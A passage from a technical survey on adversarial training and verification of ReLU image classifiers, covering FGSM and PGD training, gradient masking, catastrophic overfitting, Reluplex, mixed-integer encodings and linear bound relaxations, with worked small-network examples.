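Targeting the rival classes one by one also makes a difference for real networks. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, attacked a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network at an epsilon of 8/255 (8 brightness levels out of 255). The network's accuracy was 55.26% when the attack targeted whichever rival currently had the highest score. Accuracy fell to 49.79% when they targeted every rival in turn and counted an image as misclassified if any of those attacks succeeded.

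### Networks that are nearly affine

If a network is only approximately affine on the ball, the size of the departure limits how much FGSM can miss. Qin and colleagues define the departure as

γ = the maximum over δ in the ball of | L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇L(x) |

γ is the largest error of the tangent approximation that FGSM relies on. They prove that no permitted change δ can alter the loss by more than |δ·∇L(x)| + γ, because the change in loss equals the tangent's prediction, δ·∇L(x), plus an error of at most γ.

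FGSM falls short of the worst-case loss by at most 2γ, where γ is the largest gap between the loss and its tangent approximation within the ball. The tangent approximation reaches its maximum over the ball, L(x) + ε‖∇L(x)‖₁, at the FGSM point. The true loss at that point is therefore at least this maximum minus γ, and the true loss anywhere in the ball is at most this maximum plus γ.

This gives a test that works for any number of classes. If the cross-entropy loss is below log 2, or about 0.69, the correct class has a probability above one half, so the network classifies the input correctly. An input is therefore provably robust if its loss at the FGSM point plus 2γ is below 0.69. In the three-class example, γ is about 0.65 because the cross-entropy loss curves even though the margins do not. The sum is 1.96, so the test correctly gives no guarantee.

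γ is difficult to compute because it is itself a maximum over the ball. Qin and colleagues estimate it with 50 steps of PGD, which gives only a lower bound, but the guarantee needs an upper bound. The estimate can fail badly on the earlier two-input classifier, with margin 1 − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂ − 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.5). This margin differs from its tangent at the origin by 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.5), which is zero on 72% of the square. A gradient search that starts in this region has zero gradient and returns zero, while the true maximum is 3, at the misclassified corner (1, −1). Treating the estimate as an upper bound would lead to the false conclusion that the FGSM margin of 0.8 is the smallest in the ball. A verifier could compute a true upper bound on γ by bounding the network's outputs, but the same output bounds would bound the margin directly, without γ.

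The measured γ is still useful as a diagnostic. Qin and colleagues trained wide residual networks (a common type of deep image classifier) on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of PGD steps. With one or two steps, γ was around 10 and accuracy under their strongest attack was 0.0%. With four or more steps, γ was around 0.1 and accuracy was about 46%. Finding a γ of 10 establishes that the tangent is useless, because the search has found a point where the error is that large.

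### Defeating the attack without removing the errors

FGSM training lowers the loss at the FGSM point. This loss can fall because the worst-case loss falls, or because γ grows and the attack falls further short of the worst case. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) describes these as two different global minima of the training objective. If the network is flexible enough, the objective can be equally low at both, in which case minimizing it does not favor the robust one.

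The attack can become harmless through label leaking, in which the network classifies an image by the changes the attack made to it. In a linear two-class model, FGSM adds one fixed pattern to every image of the first class and the reverse pattern to every image of the second, so the pattern alone is enough to identify the class. Kurakin and colleagues found that their FGSM-trained ImageNet network correctly classified 76.6% of unaltered images and between 86.2% and 88.7% of FGSM images, depending on epsilon. They count a label as leaked if the network classifies an image correctly when the attack used the true label but incorrectly when it did not.

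Two comparisons support this explanation. They trained and tested one network with steps towards the least likely class, which do not use the true label, and it was 77.3% accurate on unaltered images and at most 73.4% on altered ones. In another set of runs, they trained one network with standard FGSM and another with a version that replaced the true label with the network's own prediction. Under standard FGSM with an epsilon of 8/255, the first was 85.3% accurate and the second 40.9%. Leaking can also go unnoticed. The maxout network of Goodfellow and colleagues leaked 79 labels out of 10,000 at an epsilon of 0.3, too few to outweigh the errors the attack caused.

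Gradient masking is a broader failure, in which the gradient stops being useful for finding adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues studied it in an Inception v3 image classifier that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on one-step attacks. On 1,000 test images, a one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached against an ordinary Inception v3, and 7% against the adversarially trained one. The gradient had not vanished, as its average norm was larger in the adversarially trained network (0.17 compared with 0.10). The loss curved sharply close to each image, so the gradient there was a poor predictor of the loss further away.

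A small random step before the gradient calculation got past this curvature. With the same total epsilon, it raised the trained network's error rate under attack from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps reached only 58.3%, so a random first step worked better than one that followed the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues also found that adversarial images computed on the trained network fooled Inception v4, an undefended classifier, 31.1% of the time, compared with 39.2% for images computed on the ordinary Inception v3. The training had weakened the attack as well as teaching the network to classify the attack's images.

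Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list several symptoms of masking:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
- Attacks without access to the network's gradients succeed more often than attacks with access.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- An attack without any limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
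- Raising epsilon does not raise the success rate.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences without proofs from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. PGD training was one of the two that did not. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. The list of symptoms of masking can expose a weak evaluation, but Athalye and colleagues caution that it may miss some cases. A network with none of the symptoms may also have errors that no attack has found.

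### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. They trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs with several versions of FGSM at an epsilon of 8/255, then attacked each network with 50 steps of PGD from 10 random starts.

| Attack used in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
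| The same, stopped at the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD with 7 steps (40 epochs) | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The two versions that collapsed both train almost entirely on full-size changes, and Kim and colleagues also link the collapse to this restriction. With a step of 2ε, the changes are full-size despite the random start, because the step carries every pixel to the edge of the ball, where clipping stops it. As evidence for this account, Wong and colleagues ran PGD on a collapsed network and found that PGD's perturbations lay between the centre and the edge more often than they did for a robust network.

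If PGD finds a misclassified perturbation of an image, no sound verifier can prove that the network is robust on that image. The verified accuracy of the two collapsed networks is therefore practically zero however much computing time the verifier has, even if their accuracy under FGSM is close to 100%.

The training loss does not reveal the problem. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026), accuracy under 10-step PGD falls from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch while the network continues to resist FGSM. Comparing FGSM with a stronger attack does reveal the problem. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that FGSM and PGD reach similar losses early in FGSM training but diverge once masking begins. In PGD training, the two losses stay close throughout. Wong and colleagues detect the collapse by running five steps of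 PGD on a single batch of training images after each epoch.

Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, studies "abnormal" adversarial examples, for which the attack step lowers the loss. Their number rises sharply as the collapse sets in. By the theorem of Dou and colleagues, the step can lower the loss only if a ReLU switches during it, so each abnormal example is direct evidence that the affine condition has failed. Lin also found that a training penalty against these examples prevents the collapse, which is stronger evidence that they help cause it than the timing alone.

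*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a pattern in the training data so that the network later responds to the pattern and ignores the rest of the image. Here the FGSM perturbation would act as the pattern, much as in label leaking. According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), a collapsed network has also lost nearly all the features it previously used for more than one class. This finding doesn't establish what starts the collapse.

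### Random starts and larger noise

The random start in the table above draws each pixel's initial change uniformly from −ε to ε. The choice of random start and step size can greatly affect robust accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues earlier used a random start that moved every pixel by exactly ε/2, followed by a half-size gradient step. When Wong and colleagues trained ten MNIST networks this way at ε = 0.3, robust accuracy averaged 34.58%, with a standard deviation of 36 percentage points. With uniform starts and a full step, it averaged 86.21%, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point.

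Wong and colleagues attribute the benefit of a random start to the greater variety of training perturbations. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) instead attributes it to shorter perturbations. If a pixel's starting change points in the direction of the step, its final change is ε. Otherwise, its final change is somewhere between 0 and ε. If the two directions are unrelated, the average change is three quarters of ε, and the tangent approximation is more accurate over this shorter distance. The return of the collapse at large step sizes fits this explanation. However, a later method, N-FGSM, also prevents the collapse, even though it draws its noise from a range wider than ε and, according to You and Lee's *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2025), does not clip the result. Shortening the perturbations therefore cannot be the only remedy.

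Random starts often only delay the collapse. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that they moved it on CIFAR-10 from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70, well after the 30 epochs for which Wong and colleagues trained. Random starts also become less effective as epsilon grows. At 16/255, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* reports 22.24% accuracy under PGD after FGSM training with random starts, compared with 30.65% after PGD training. In Lin's thesis, an FGSM run with random starts at this epsilon collapsed at epoch 9.

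*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that random starts work mainly by letting the network recover from a collapse. To test this, the experimenters removed the random start and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse began. The network lost and regained its robustness several times and was robust at the end, whereas a run with random starts alone collapsed permanently after about 15,000 batches.

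### Penalties for non-linearity

A more direct remedy is to penalize the loss's departure from linearity. Qin and colleagues add multiples of γ and |δ·∇L(x)|, the two terms in their bound, to the ordinary training loss, and use a short gradient search to find the δ with the largest tangent error. With a two-step search and a penalty on γ alone, their network reached 44.50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their strongest attack, while adversarial training with two PGD steps gave 0%. On ImageNet at an epsilon of 4/255, the full penalty gave 47.0%, compared with 39.7% for PGD training with 30 steps, and training took 7 hours instead of 36.

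Cheaper penalties check linearity at fewer points. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* measures the tangent error only at the FGSM point. GradAlign, the penalty from *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, compares the gradient at the image with the gradient at one random point in the ball:

1 − cos( ∇L(x), ∇L(x + η) )

Here η is the random change and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The penalty is zero when the gradients point the same way, so the first gradient still gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest at x + η.

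You and Lee keep the attack unchanged and replace the training loss with an upper bound. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores, and its curvature never exceeds one half. If the perturbation changes the list of scores by d, the loss therefore rises by at most the linear estimate for d plus a quarter of d's squared length. This bound applies only to the image that the attack has computed. Certified training bounds the loss over the whole ball, which none of the remedies here does.

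### Starting from a robust network

The starting weights also affect whether FGSM training collapses. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) took a Swin transformer (a large image classifier) already trained for robustness and adapted it to new datasets with FGSM or 7-step PGD. FGSM caused no collapse at epsilons of 4/255 and 8/255. The models adapted with FGSM were less accurate under a 10-step PGD attack than those adapted with PGD, by an average of 0.39 and 1.39 points respectively, but took about a quarter of the time to train. A smaller network trained from scratch with FGSM at 8/255 ended with almost no resistance to PGD.

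The protection has limits. When Zhao and Bagchi updated all the weights on Caltech256, a collection of photographs in 256 object categories, overfitting began at an epsilon of 12/255. At 16/255, the best accuracy under PGD was 10 points below that of PGD training. When they updated only the final layer, they saw no collapse even at 32/255. They suggest that a network with few adjustable weights cannot distort its features enough to reach the degenerate minimum that Tramèr and colleagues described.

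Random starts and GradAlign did not help in this setting. At 8/255 on Caltech256, average accuracy under PGD was 53.68% with plain FGSM, 53.28% with random starts and 53.68% with GradAlign, which took 51% longer to train.

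## Exact verification by solving constraints

When some ReLUs switch between active and inactive inside the ball, a complete verifier can still prove or refute the ball claim by treating each ReLU's two phases as separate cases.

### Turning the claim into a search

The negation of the ball claim is that some permitted image x′ has a margin of zero or less. A verifier writes the negation as a list of constraints on unknown numbers:

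- Each pixel x′ᵢ lies between xᵢ − ε and xᵢ + ε, and also between 0 and 1.
- Each ReLU input s equals a weighted sum of the previous layer's numbers plus a constant.
- Each ReLU output z equals max(0, s).
- At least one rival class scores as high as the correct class.

A solver then looks for values that satisfy all the constraints. If it finds them, the pixel values form an adversarial example, which anyone can check by running the network. If it proves that no such values exist, the network classifies every image in the ball correctly.

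The weights are known constants, so for any one rival class only the ReLU constraints are nonlinear. They become linear once the phases are fixed. An active ReLU has z = s and s ≥ 0, while an inactive one has z = 0 and s ≤ 0. The simplest exact method solves one linear program (a set of linear constraints, usually with a quantity to minimize) for every combination of phases. Solvers handle each linear program quickly, but a network with 400 ReLUs has about 10¹²⁰ combinations, so practical verifiers must skip nearly all of them.

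### A two-ReLU network worked by hand

With two ReLUs there are only four combinations. Take a classifier with two inputs and the margin

m(x₁, x₂) = 3.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 0.5) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 0.5)

If the starting point is (0, 0) and epsilon is 1, both inputs range from −1 to 1. In each case, the margin is given by a linear formula that applies only in the part of the square where the phase conditions hold.

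| Active ReLUs | Margin | Lowest margin | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2.5 − 2x₁ | 0.5 | x₁ = 1, any x₂ |
| First only | 3 − x₁ − x₂ | 1.5 | (0.5, 1) |
| Second only | 3 − x₁ + x₂ | 1.5 | (0.5, −1) |
| Neither | 3.5 | 3.5 | everywhere in this case |

The four cases cover the whole square, so the lowest margin in the ball is exactly 0.5 and the network is robust there.

FGSM finds the same value. Both ReLUs are active at the origin, where the gradient of the margin is (−2, 0), so the attack moves to (1, 0) and the margin falls to 0.5. This is the worst case, but the attack alone does not show this. The conditions from the previous section do not show it either, because both ReLUs switch inside the square and the derivative with respect to x₂ changes sign.

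### Reluplex

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a verifier that splits a ReLU into its two phases only when necessary. The verifier extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Simplex keeps a trial value for every unknown, and these values always satisfy the equations. Some values may lie outside their permitted ranges, so the algorithm corrects them one at a time, adjusting other unknowns to keep the equations satisfied.

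Reluplex represents each ReLU by two unknowns, its input s and its output z, and allows them to disagree temporarily. Katz and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on a network with one input x and the output y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). They ask whether some x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1. In outline, the search runs as follows:

1. Every unknown starts at zero. This puts y below its range, so the algorithm raises it to 0.5.
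2. Since y must equal z₁ + z₂, it raises z₁ to 0.5.
3. The first ReLU now has an output of 0.5 and an input of 0, so the algorithm raises s₁ to 0.5.
4. Since s₁ must equal x and s₂ must equal −x, it sets x to 0.5 and s₂ to −0.5. The second ReLU's output is still 0, which is correct for a negative input.

All the constraints now hold, so x = 0.5 is a solution. The algorithm found it without splitting either ReLU. In the experiments, the algorithm split a ReLU only after repairing it five times.

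Reluplex also tightens the ranges of the unknowns as it goes, which can fix a ReLU's phase without a split. For the two-ReLU network above, a margin of zero or less would require z₁ + z₂ ≥ 3.5. Neither ReLU's input can exceed 2.5 in the square, so neither output can, and each output must be at least 1. Both ReLUs must then be active, which makes the margin 2.5 − 2x₁, which is at least 0.5. This contradiction proves the ball claim without examining the other three cases.

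When a contradiction appears after several nested splits, Reluplex identifies which split caused it and undoes all the later ones at once. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was enough to fix the phases of all the others.

The researchers tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had five inputs and 300 ReLUs. On eight simple queries that all had solutions, Reluplex solved each one within 93 seconds. Gurobi, a commercial optimization program, solved three and reached the four-hour time limit on the other five. It timed out whenever a query required case-splitting. Of four general-purpose logic solvers, two solved two queries each and two solved none.

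Katz and colleagues also checked ball claims for one of these networks, using five inputs and five values of epsilon. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds at an epsilon of 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1. For another, Reluplex proved robustness at 0.025 and found a counterexample at 0.05. The method is sound and complete in exact arithmetic, but the program uses faster floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors weaken the guarantee. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the approach to convolutional networks.

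### The mixed-integer encoding

Tjeng and colleagues leave the case-splitting to a general optimization program. They give each unstable ReLU an extra unknown a, which must be 0 (inactive) or 1 (active). If the ReLU's input s always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the following constraints are equivalent to z = max(0, s):

z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, z ≤ u·a, z ≤ s − l·(1 − a)

When a = 0, the first and third constraints force z = 0, and the second then requires s ≤ 0. The fourth becomes s ≥ l + z, which already holds. When a = 1, the second and fourth force z = s, the first requires s ≥ 0, and the third only repeats the known limit u. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, in which every constraint is linear but some unknowns must be whole numbers.

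The solver first lets each a take any value from 0 to 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. If this easier problem has no solution, neither does the original, and the proof is complete. Otherwise the solver may have to fix one a at 0 and then at 1, and repeat the process in each branch.

In the two-ReLU network, l is −1.5 and u is 2.5 for both ReLUs. At the point (1, 0), both true outputs are 1.5, but setting each a to 0.75 allows each output to reach 1.875. Their sum is then 3.75, which makes the margin appear negative, so the solver has to branch. With a₁ = 0, the first output is 0 and the second is at most 2.5, so the margin is at least 1 and this branch is closed. With a₁ = 1, the solver has to branch again on a₂, and the margin is at least 1 for a₂ = 0 and at least 0.5 for a₂ = 1. Three cases are therefore enough.

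The bounds l and u must hold for the whole ball, and computing them takes up most of the running time on easy images. Tjeng and colleagues compute them with two procedures. Interval arithmetic adds up the most extreme values that each term of a weighted sum can take, ignoring any dependence between the terms. It is fast, but its ranges can become very wide in later layers. The slower procedure solves linear programs for the smallest and largest possible input to a ReLU, taking all earlier layers into account.

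Their method, progressive tightening, first bounds each ReLU's input with interval arithmetic. If the bounds show that the ReLU is always active or always inactive, the method stops there, because the ReLU needs no extra unknown and a tighter range would not improve its encoding. It uses the linear programs only for the remaining ReLUs.

To measure how much each refinement helped, they removed the refinements one at a time and verified a convolutional MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs at an epsilon of 0.1. The network came from certified training. The table gives the mean time per image in seconds.

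| Version | Computing ranges | Main search | Total | Images timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.44 | 0.08 | 3.52 | 0% |
| Without progressive tightening | 7.66 | 0.11 | 7.77 | 0% |
| Ranges computed for all valid images, not for the ball | 1.49 | 56.47 | 57.96 | 0.47% |
| Same limit M on both sides | 4,465.11 | 133.03 | 4,598.15 | 3.00% |

Computing ranges for all valid images requires only one calculation for the whole test set, which took about an hour and is not included in the table. But many more ReLUs can switch over that larger set, and the main search took about 700 times as long. In the last row, the encoding replaces l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u, which made the method about 1,300 times slower. Most of the extra time went into computing ranges, probably because the looser constraints also weaken the linear programs for later layers.

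Tjeng and colleagues found that their verifier was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong answer on small MNIST networks. The comparison is approximate because the Reluplex times came from an earlier paper. Speed also depends on the optimization program. On the network in the table, the mean time was 3.52 seconds with Gurobi but 18.92 and 35.78 seconds with two open-source alternatives.

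### How far adversarial training moves the nearest error

A complete verifier can also measure the distance from an image to the nearest input that a network misclassifies. Carlini and colleagues used Reluplex in this way to test whether PGD training makes a network more robust or only defeats known attacks. They trained a small MNIST network with three layers of 24 hidden units, which was 97% accurate, and a second version with PGD training. They picked 10 test images arbitrarily and tried to get each one classified as each of the nine other digits, for a total of 90 searches per network.

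Each search started from an adversarial image found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, an iterative method that tries to minimize the change to the original image. The lower limit started at zero and the upper limit at the adversarial image's distance from the original, measured as the largest change to any pixel. Reluplex determined whether an image of the target class existed within a distance between the two limits. Finding one lowered the upper limit, and proving that none existed raised the lower limit. The search stopped when the limits were less than 0.001 apart, which takes about six halvings from a distance of 0.04 and eight from 0.2.

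Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 searches on the ordinary network and 81 on the PGD-trained one. For the 35 that it finished on both, the mean minimal distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165, an increase of about 320%. The paper gives the increase as 423%, which is apparently the ratio of the two distances. In 7 of the 35 cases, PGD training made the network less robust, reducing the minimal distance by an average of 12.8%.

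Reluplex proved these distances, so they hold for any attack, including FGSM, and the improvement is real in most of these cases. However, Carlini and colleagues tested a network trained with PGD and did not test one trained with FGSM.

The 35 cases are also a selected sample, because a case counted only if Reluplex finished on both networks. On the PGD-trained network, the mean over all 81 finished searches was 0.193, compared with 0.165 for the shared cases. Carlini and colleagues also report averages over all 90 searches, using the smallest distance found before time ran out for those that didn't finish. These averages are 0.061 and 0.203, a ratio of 3.3, but the unfinished searches give only upper limits. The sample is also small, and each image was used in nine searches, one for each target class. The average over those classes is larger than the distance to the nearest error in any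 class.

The same searches showed that the iterative Carlini–Wagner attack found changes about 12% larger than the minimal ones on average, for both the ordinary and the PGD-trained network. Carlini and colleagues took this as a sign that PGD training had not merely adapted to one kind of attack. In many cases, though, the minimal change was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's best, because the attack had descended towards a worse local minimum. Taking a small step towards the true minimum before starting led the attack there, but random first steps helped little.

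### What complexity theory implies

Katz and colleagues argued that finding a counterexample is NP-complete. This means that a computer can check a proposed counterexample in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size), and that a polynomial-time method for finding counterexamples would give one for every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Proving robustness means showing that no counterexample exists, so it is at least as hard in general.

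The argument translates 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the problem is to find true-or-false values that satisfy all of them. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and replaces "not r" with 1 − r. It then computes each clause as

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

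where q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the clause's three terms. This is 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the clauses, and the sum equals the number of clauses exactly when the inputs satisfy the formula. A verifier that could always decide whether this output is possible could therefore solve 3-SAT.

*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired gaps in the original proof. One gap was that the condition meant to exclude inputs between 0 and 1 also accepted 0.5. (Requiring ReLU(0.1 − x) + ReLU(x − 0.9) to equal 0.1 works, because between 0 and 1 this holds only at the two ends.) Another was that a counterexample might need too many digits to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of ReLU phases as the proposed solution, which can be checked in polynomial time with a linear program. They also show that the problem remains NP-complete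 for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

NP-completeness does not imply that verification takes exponential time. Even if no polynomial-time method exists, the best running time could lie between polynomial and exponential. To argue that the time was exponential, researchers used to assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that 3-SAT with n variables takes time at least 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with an algorithm whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity.

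The refutation removes the support for a result in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025), which used the hypothesis to show that listing all of a network's linear pieces is essentially the best possible verification method in the worst case. For d inputs and ℓ layers with up to n units each, the number of pieces can grow as n^((ℓ−1)d). A faster method may exist, but the refutation doesn't provide one. Fortnow points out that the new algorithm does not speed up NP problems in general, because translating them into 3-SAT can add too many variables.

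Froese and colleagues also prove hardness results under a different assumption. These indicate that even for a fixed number of layers, no method runs in time f(d) times a fixed power of the network's size, for any function f. All such results concern the worst possible networks, and trained networks can be much easier to verify.

### Unstable ReLUs and running time

Sälzer and Lange note that the problem takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, because a verifier can try every combination of phases. For a claim about a ball, the verifier only has to try combinations for the unstable ReLUs. If there are k of them, it solves at most 2ᵏ linear programs for each rival class, however large the network is.

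Measurements by Tjeng and colleagues on MNIST at an epsilon of 0.1 fit this account. The verifier can also rule out a rival class in advance if its highest possible score in the ball is lower than another class's lowest possible score. All the figures except the total number of ReLUs are averages per image.

| Network and training | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Classes ruled out | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
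| Small convolutional, certified training | 4,804 | 121 | 6.57 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional, PGD training | 4,804 | 546 | 3.14 | 135.7 s |
| Large convolutional, certified training | 48,064 | 312 | 6.87 | 46.3 s |
| Two hidden layers, PGD training | 400 | 55 | 4.77 | 3.7 s |
| One hidden layer, another form of certified training | 500 | 298 | 0.00 | 312.4 s |

The first two networks have the same architecture, but the PGD-trained one has 4.5 times as many unstable ReLUs and took 39 times as long to verify. The slowest network in the table has only 500 ReLUs, while one with nearly 100 times as many took about a seventh of the time.

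The number of unstable ReLUs does not fully predict verification time. A CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs had 1,906 unstable ones at an epsilon of 8/255, but verification took only 15.2 seconds on average. The verifier ruled out an average of 6.94 classes for this network, compared with none for the slowest network in the table.

Solvers also usually stay far below the limit of 2ᵏ. For the PGD-trained network with 400 ReLUs, 55 unstable ReLUs allow more than 10¹⁶ combinations, but the solver examined only 87 branches per image on average. It needed no branching for at least half the images and 103,481 branches for the hardest. A mean time therefore doesn't show whether a few images took far longer than the rest.

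Training affects how many ReLUs are unstable. Tjeng and colleagues believe that training a network to resist small changes keeps more of its ReLUs in a single phase within the ball. This might explain why Reluplex finished more than twice as many searches on Carlini and colleagues' PGD-trained network as on their ordinary one. Carlini and colleagues tested a related explanation by counting the ReLUs that changed phase between each image and its adversarial example, and found no significant difference between the networks. But this count compares only two points, so it misses any ReLU that changes phase only elsewhere in the ball.

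Removing small weights can also make a network easier to verify. Tjeng and colleagues took the slowest network in the table, set the smallest 80% of the weights in its first layer and the smallest 25% in its second to zero, and rescaled the rest. The mean verification time fell from 312.4 to 69.7 seconds, and the share of images that timed out fell from 16.5% to 3.2%. Verified accuracy rose from 69.2% to 81.7%, although the verifier found adversarial examples for slightly more images than before. The modified network was therefore probably no more robust than the original, but the verifier could finish more proofs.

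## Faster proofs from bounds and relaxations

An exact search can take hours on a single image when many ReLUs are unstable. Most verifiers therefore start with a faster step, computing a provable lower bound on the margin over the whole ball. If the bound is positive, the network classifies every image in the ball correctly, but a negative bound is inconclusive because the true minimum may still be positive.

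To find a lower bound on the margin, the verifier replaces the set of values that the network can produce with a relaxation, which is a simpler set that contains it. The minimum margin over this larger set is easier to find and can't be higher than the true minimum, so the method is sound. It is incomplete because the extra points may include some with a negative margin.

The two-ReLU network from the previous section, whose lowest margin is exactly 0.5, shows how much the methods differ.

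| Method | Proved lower limit on the margin |
|---|---|
| Interval bounds | −1.5 |
| Linear bounds | −0.25 |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 0.197 |
| Linear bounds with branching | 0.5 |

The first two leave the question open and the last two prove the ball claim.

### Interval bounds

Interval arithmetic computes a lower and an upper bound for every value in the network, using each layer's bounds to compute the next layer's. The bounds are exact in the first layer. There, the input to a ReLU with weights w can rise or fall from its value at the original image by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights, as in a linear classifier.

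In the example, the margin is 3.5 − ReLU(s₁) − ReLU(s₂), with s₁ = x₁ + x₂ + 0.5 and s₂ = x₁ − x₂ + 0.5. Both ReLU inputs range from −1.5 to 2.5, so both outputs range from 0 to 2.5, and the margin is at least 3.5 − 2.5 − 2.5 = −1.5. This bound is far too low because the intervals limit each output separately, while no single image brings both outputs to 2.5. The first reaches 2.5 only at (1, 1) and the second only at (1, −1).

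Interval arithmetic becomes less precise with depth. Suppose that two units in a layer always have the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, and that the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic returns the range from −1 to 1 and uses it to compute the ranges for the following layer. The method takes about as much computation as running the network twice, so verifiers still use it for rough first ranges, and some training methods include it in the training loss.

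### Linear bounds carried back through the layers

A better method keeps track of how the numbers depend on the input. It encloses each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. If the ReLU's input s lies between a negative l and a positive u, then its output z satisfies

αs ≤ z ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. With l = −1.5 and u = 2.5 it is 0.625s + 0.9375.

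The verifier then works backwards from the margin:

1. It writes the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. It replaces each output with a line. An output that lowers the margin gets its upper line, and one that raises the margin gets its lower line, so the new expression can't exceed the true margin.
3. It substitutes the formula for each ReLU input in terms of the previous layer's outputs and collects the terms.
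4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until only the pixels remain.

The result is a linear function g·x′ + h that lies below the margin everywhere in the ball. Its minimum over the ball is g·x + h − ε‖g‖₁, by the same calculation that gives the worst case for a linear classifier. In effect, the verifier runs FGSM, which is exact for linear classifiers, on a linear classifier that is provably no more robust than the network.

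In the example, both outputs lower the margin, so both get the upper line:

margin ≥ 3.5 − (0.625s₁ + 0.9375) − (0.625s₂ + 0.9375)

Since s₁ + s₂ = 2x₁ + 1, this simplifies to 1 − 1.25x₁, which has a minimum of −0.25 at x₁ = 1. x₂ has cancelled out, which interval arithmetic could not do. The minimum is still negative, so the proof still fails, though by much less.

The lines depend on l and u, so the verifier first has to find these limits for every ReLU. It works layer by layer, using the same backward procedure to bound each ReLU's input. A loose range in an early layer makes the upper line there looser, which loosens the ranges in all later layers.

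Verifiers differ mainly in how they choose the lower line. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) explain in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that Fast-Lin and DeepZ give it the same slope as the upper line. CROWN and DeepPoly drop this restriction and get tighter bounds. CROWN sets the lower line's slope, α, to 1 if u is larger than −l and to 0 otherwise.

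α-CROWN treats the slopes as adjustable and improves them by gradient ascent on the final bound. Take the margin 0.5 − x + ReLU(x) with x between −1 and 0.8. Here −l is larger than u, so CROWN's rule sets α to 0. The lower limit is then 0.5 − x at x = 0.8, or −0.3, and the proof fails. For a general α the limit is −0.3 + 0.8α, so gradient ascent pushes α up to 1 and the limit to 0.5, which is the true minimum. Every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the program can stop at any step and keep the best result so far. It needs no linear-programming solver, and a GPU can process many bounds at once.

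### Why these bounds fail after attack training

The slopes do not help in the two-ReLU example, which uses only upper lines, and neither does any other method that relaxes each ReLU separately. The mixed-integer solver had to branch because of the point (1, 0) with both outputs at 1.875. This point satisfies every constraint on each ReLU alone and gives a margin of −0.25. To rule it out, a verifier has to consider both ReLUs together.

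Every unstable ReLU adds an error of this kind. When s = 0, the true output is 0, but the upper line in the example allows values up to 0.9375. A ReLU that stays on or off throughout the ball adds none. The bounds are tight on a network with few unstable ReLUs and get worse as their number grows and their input ranges widen.

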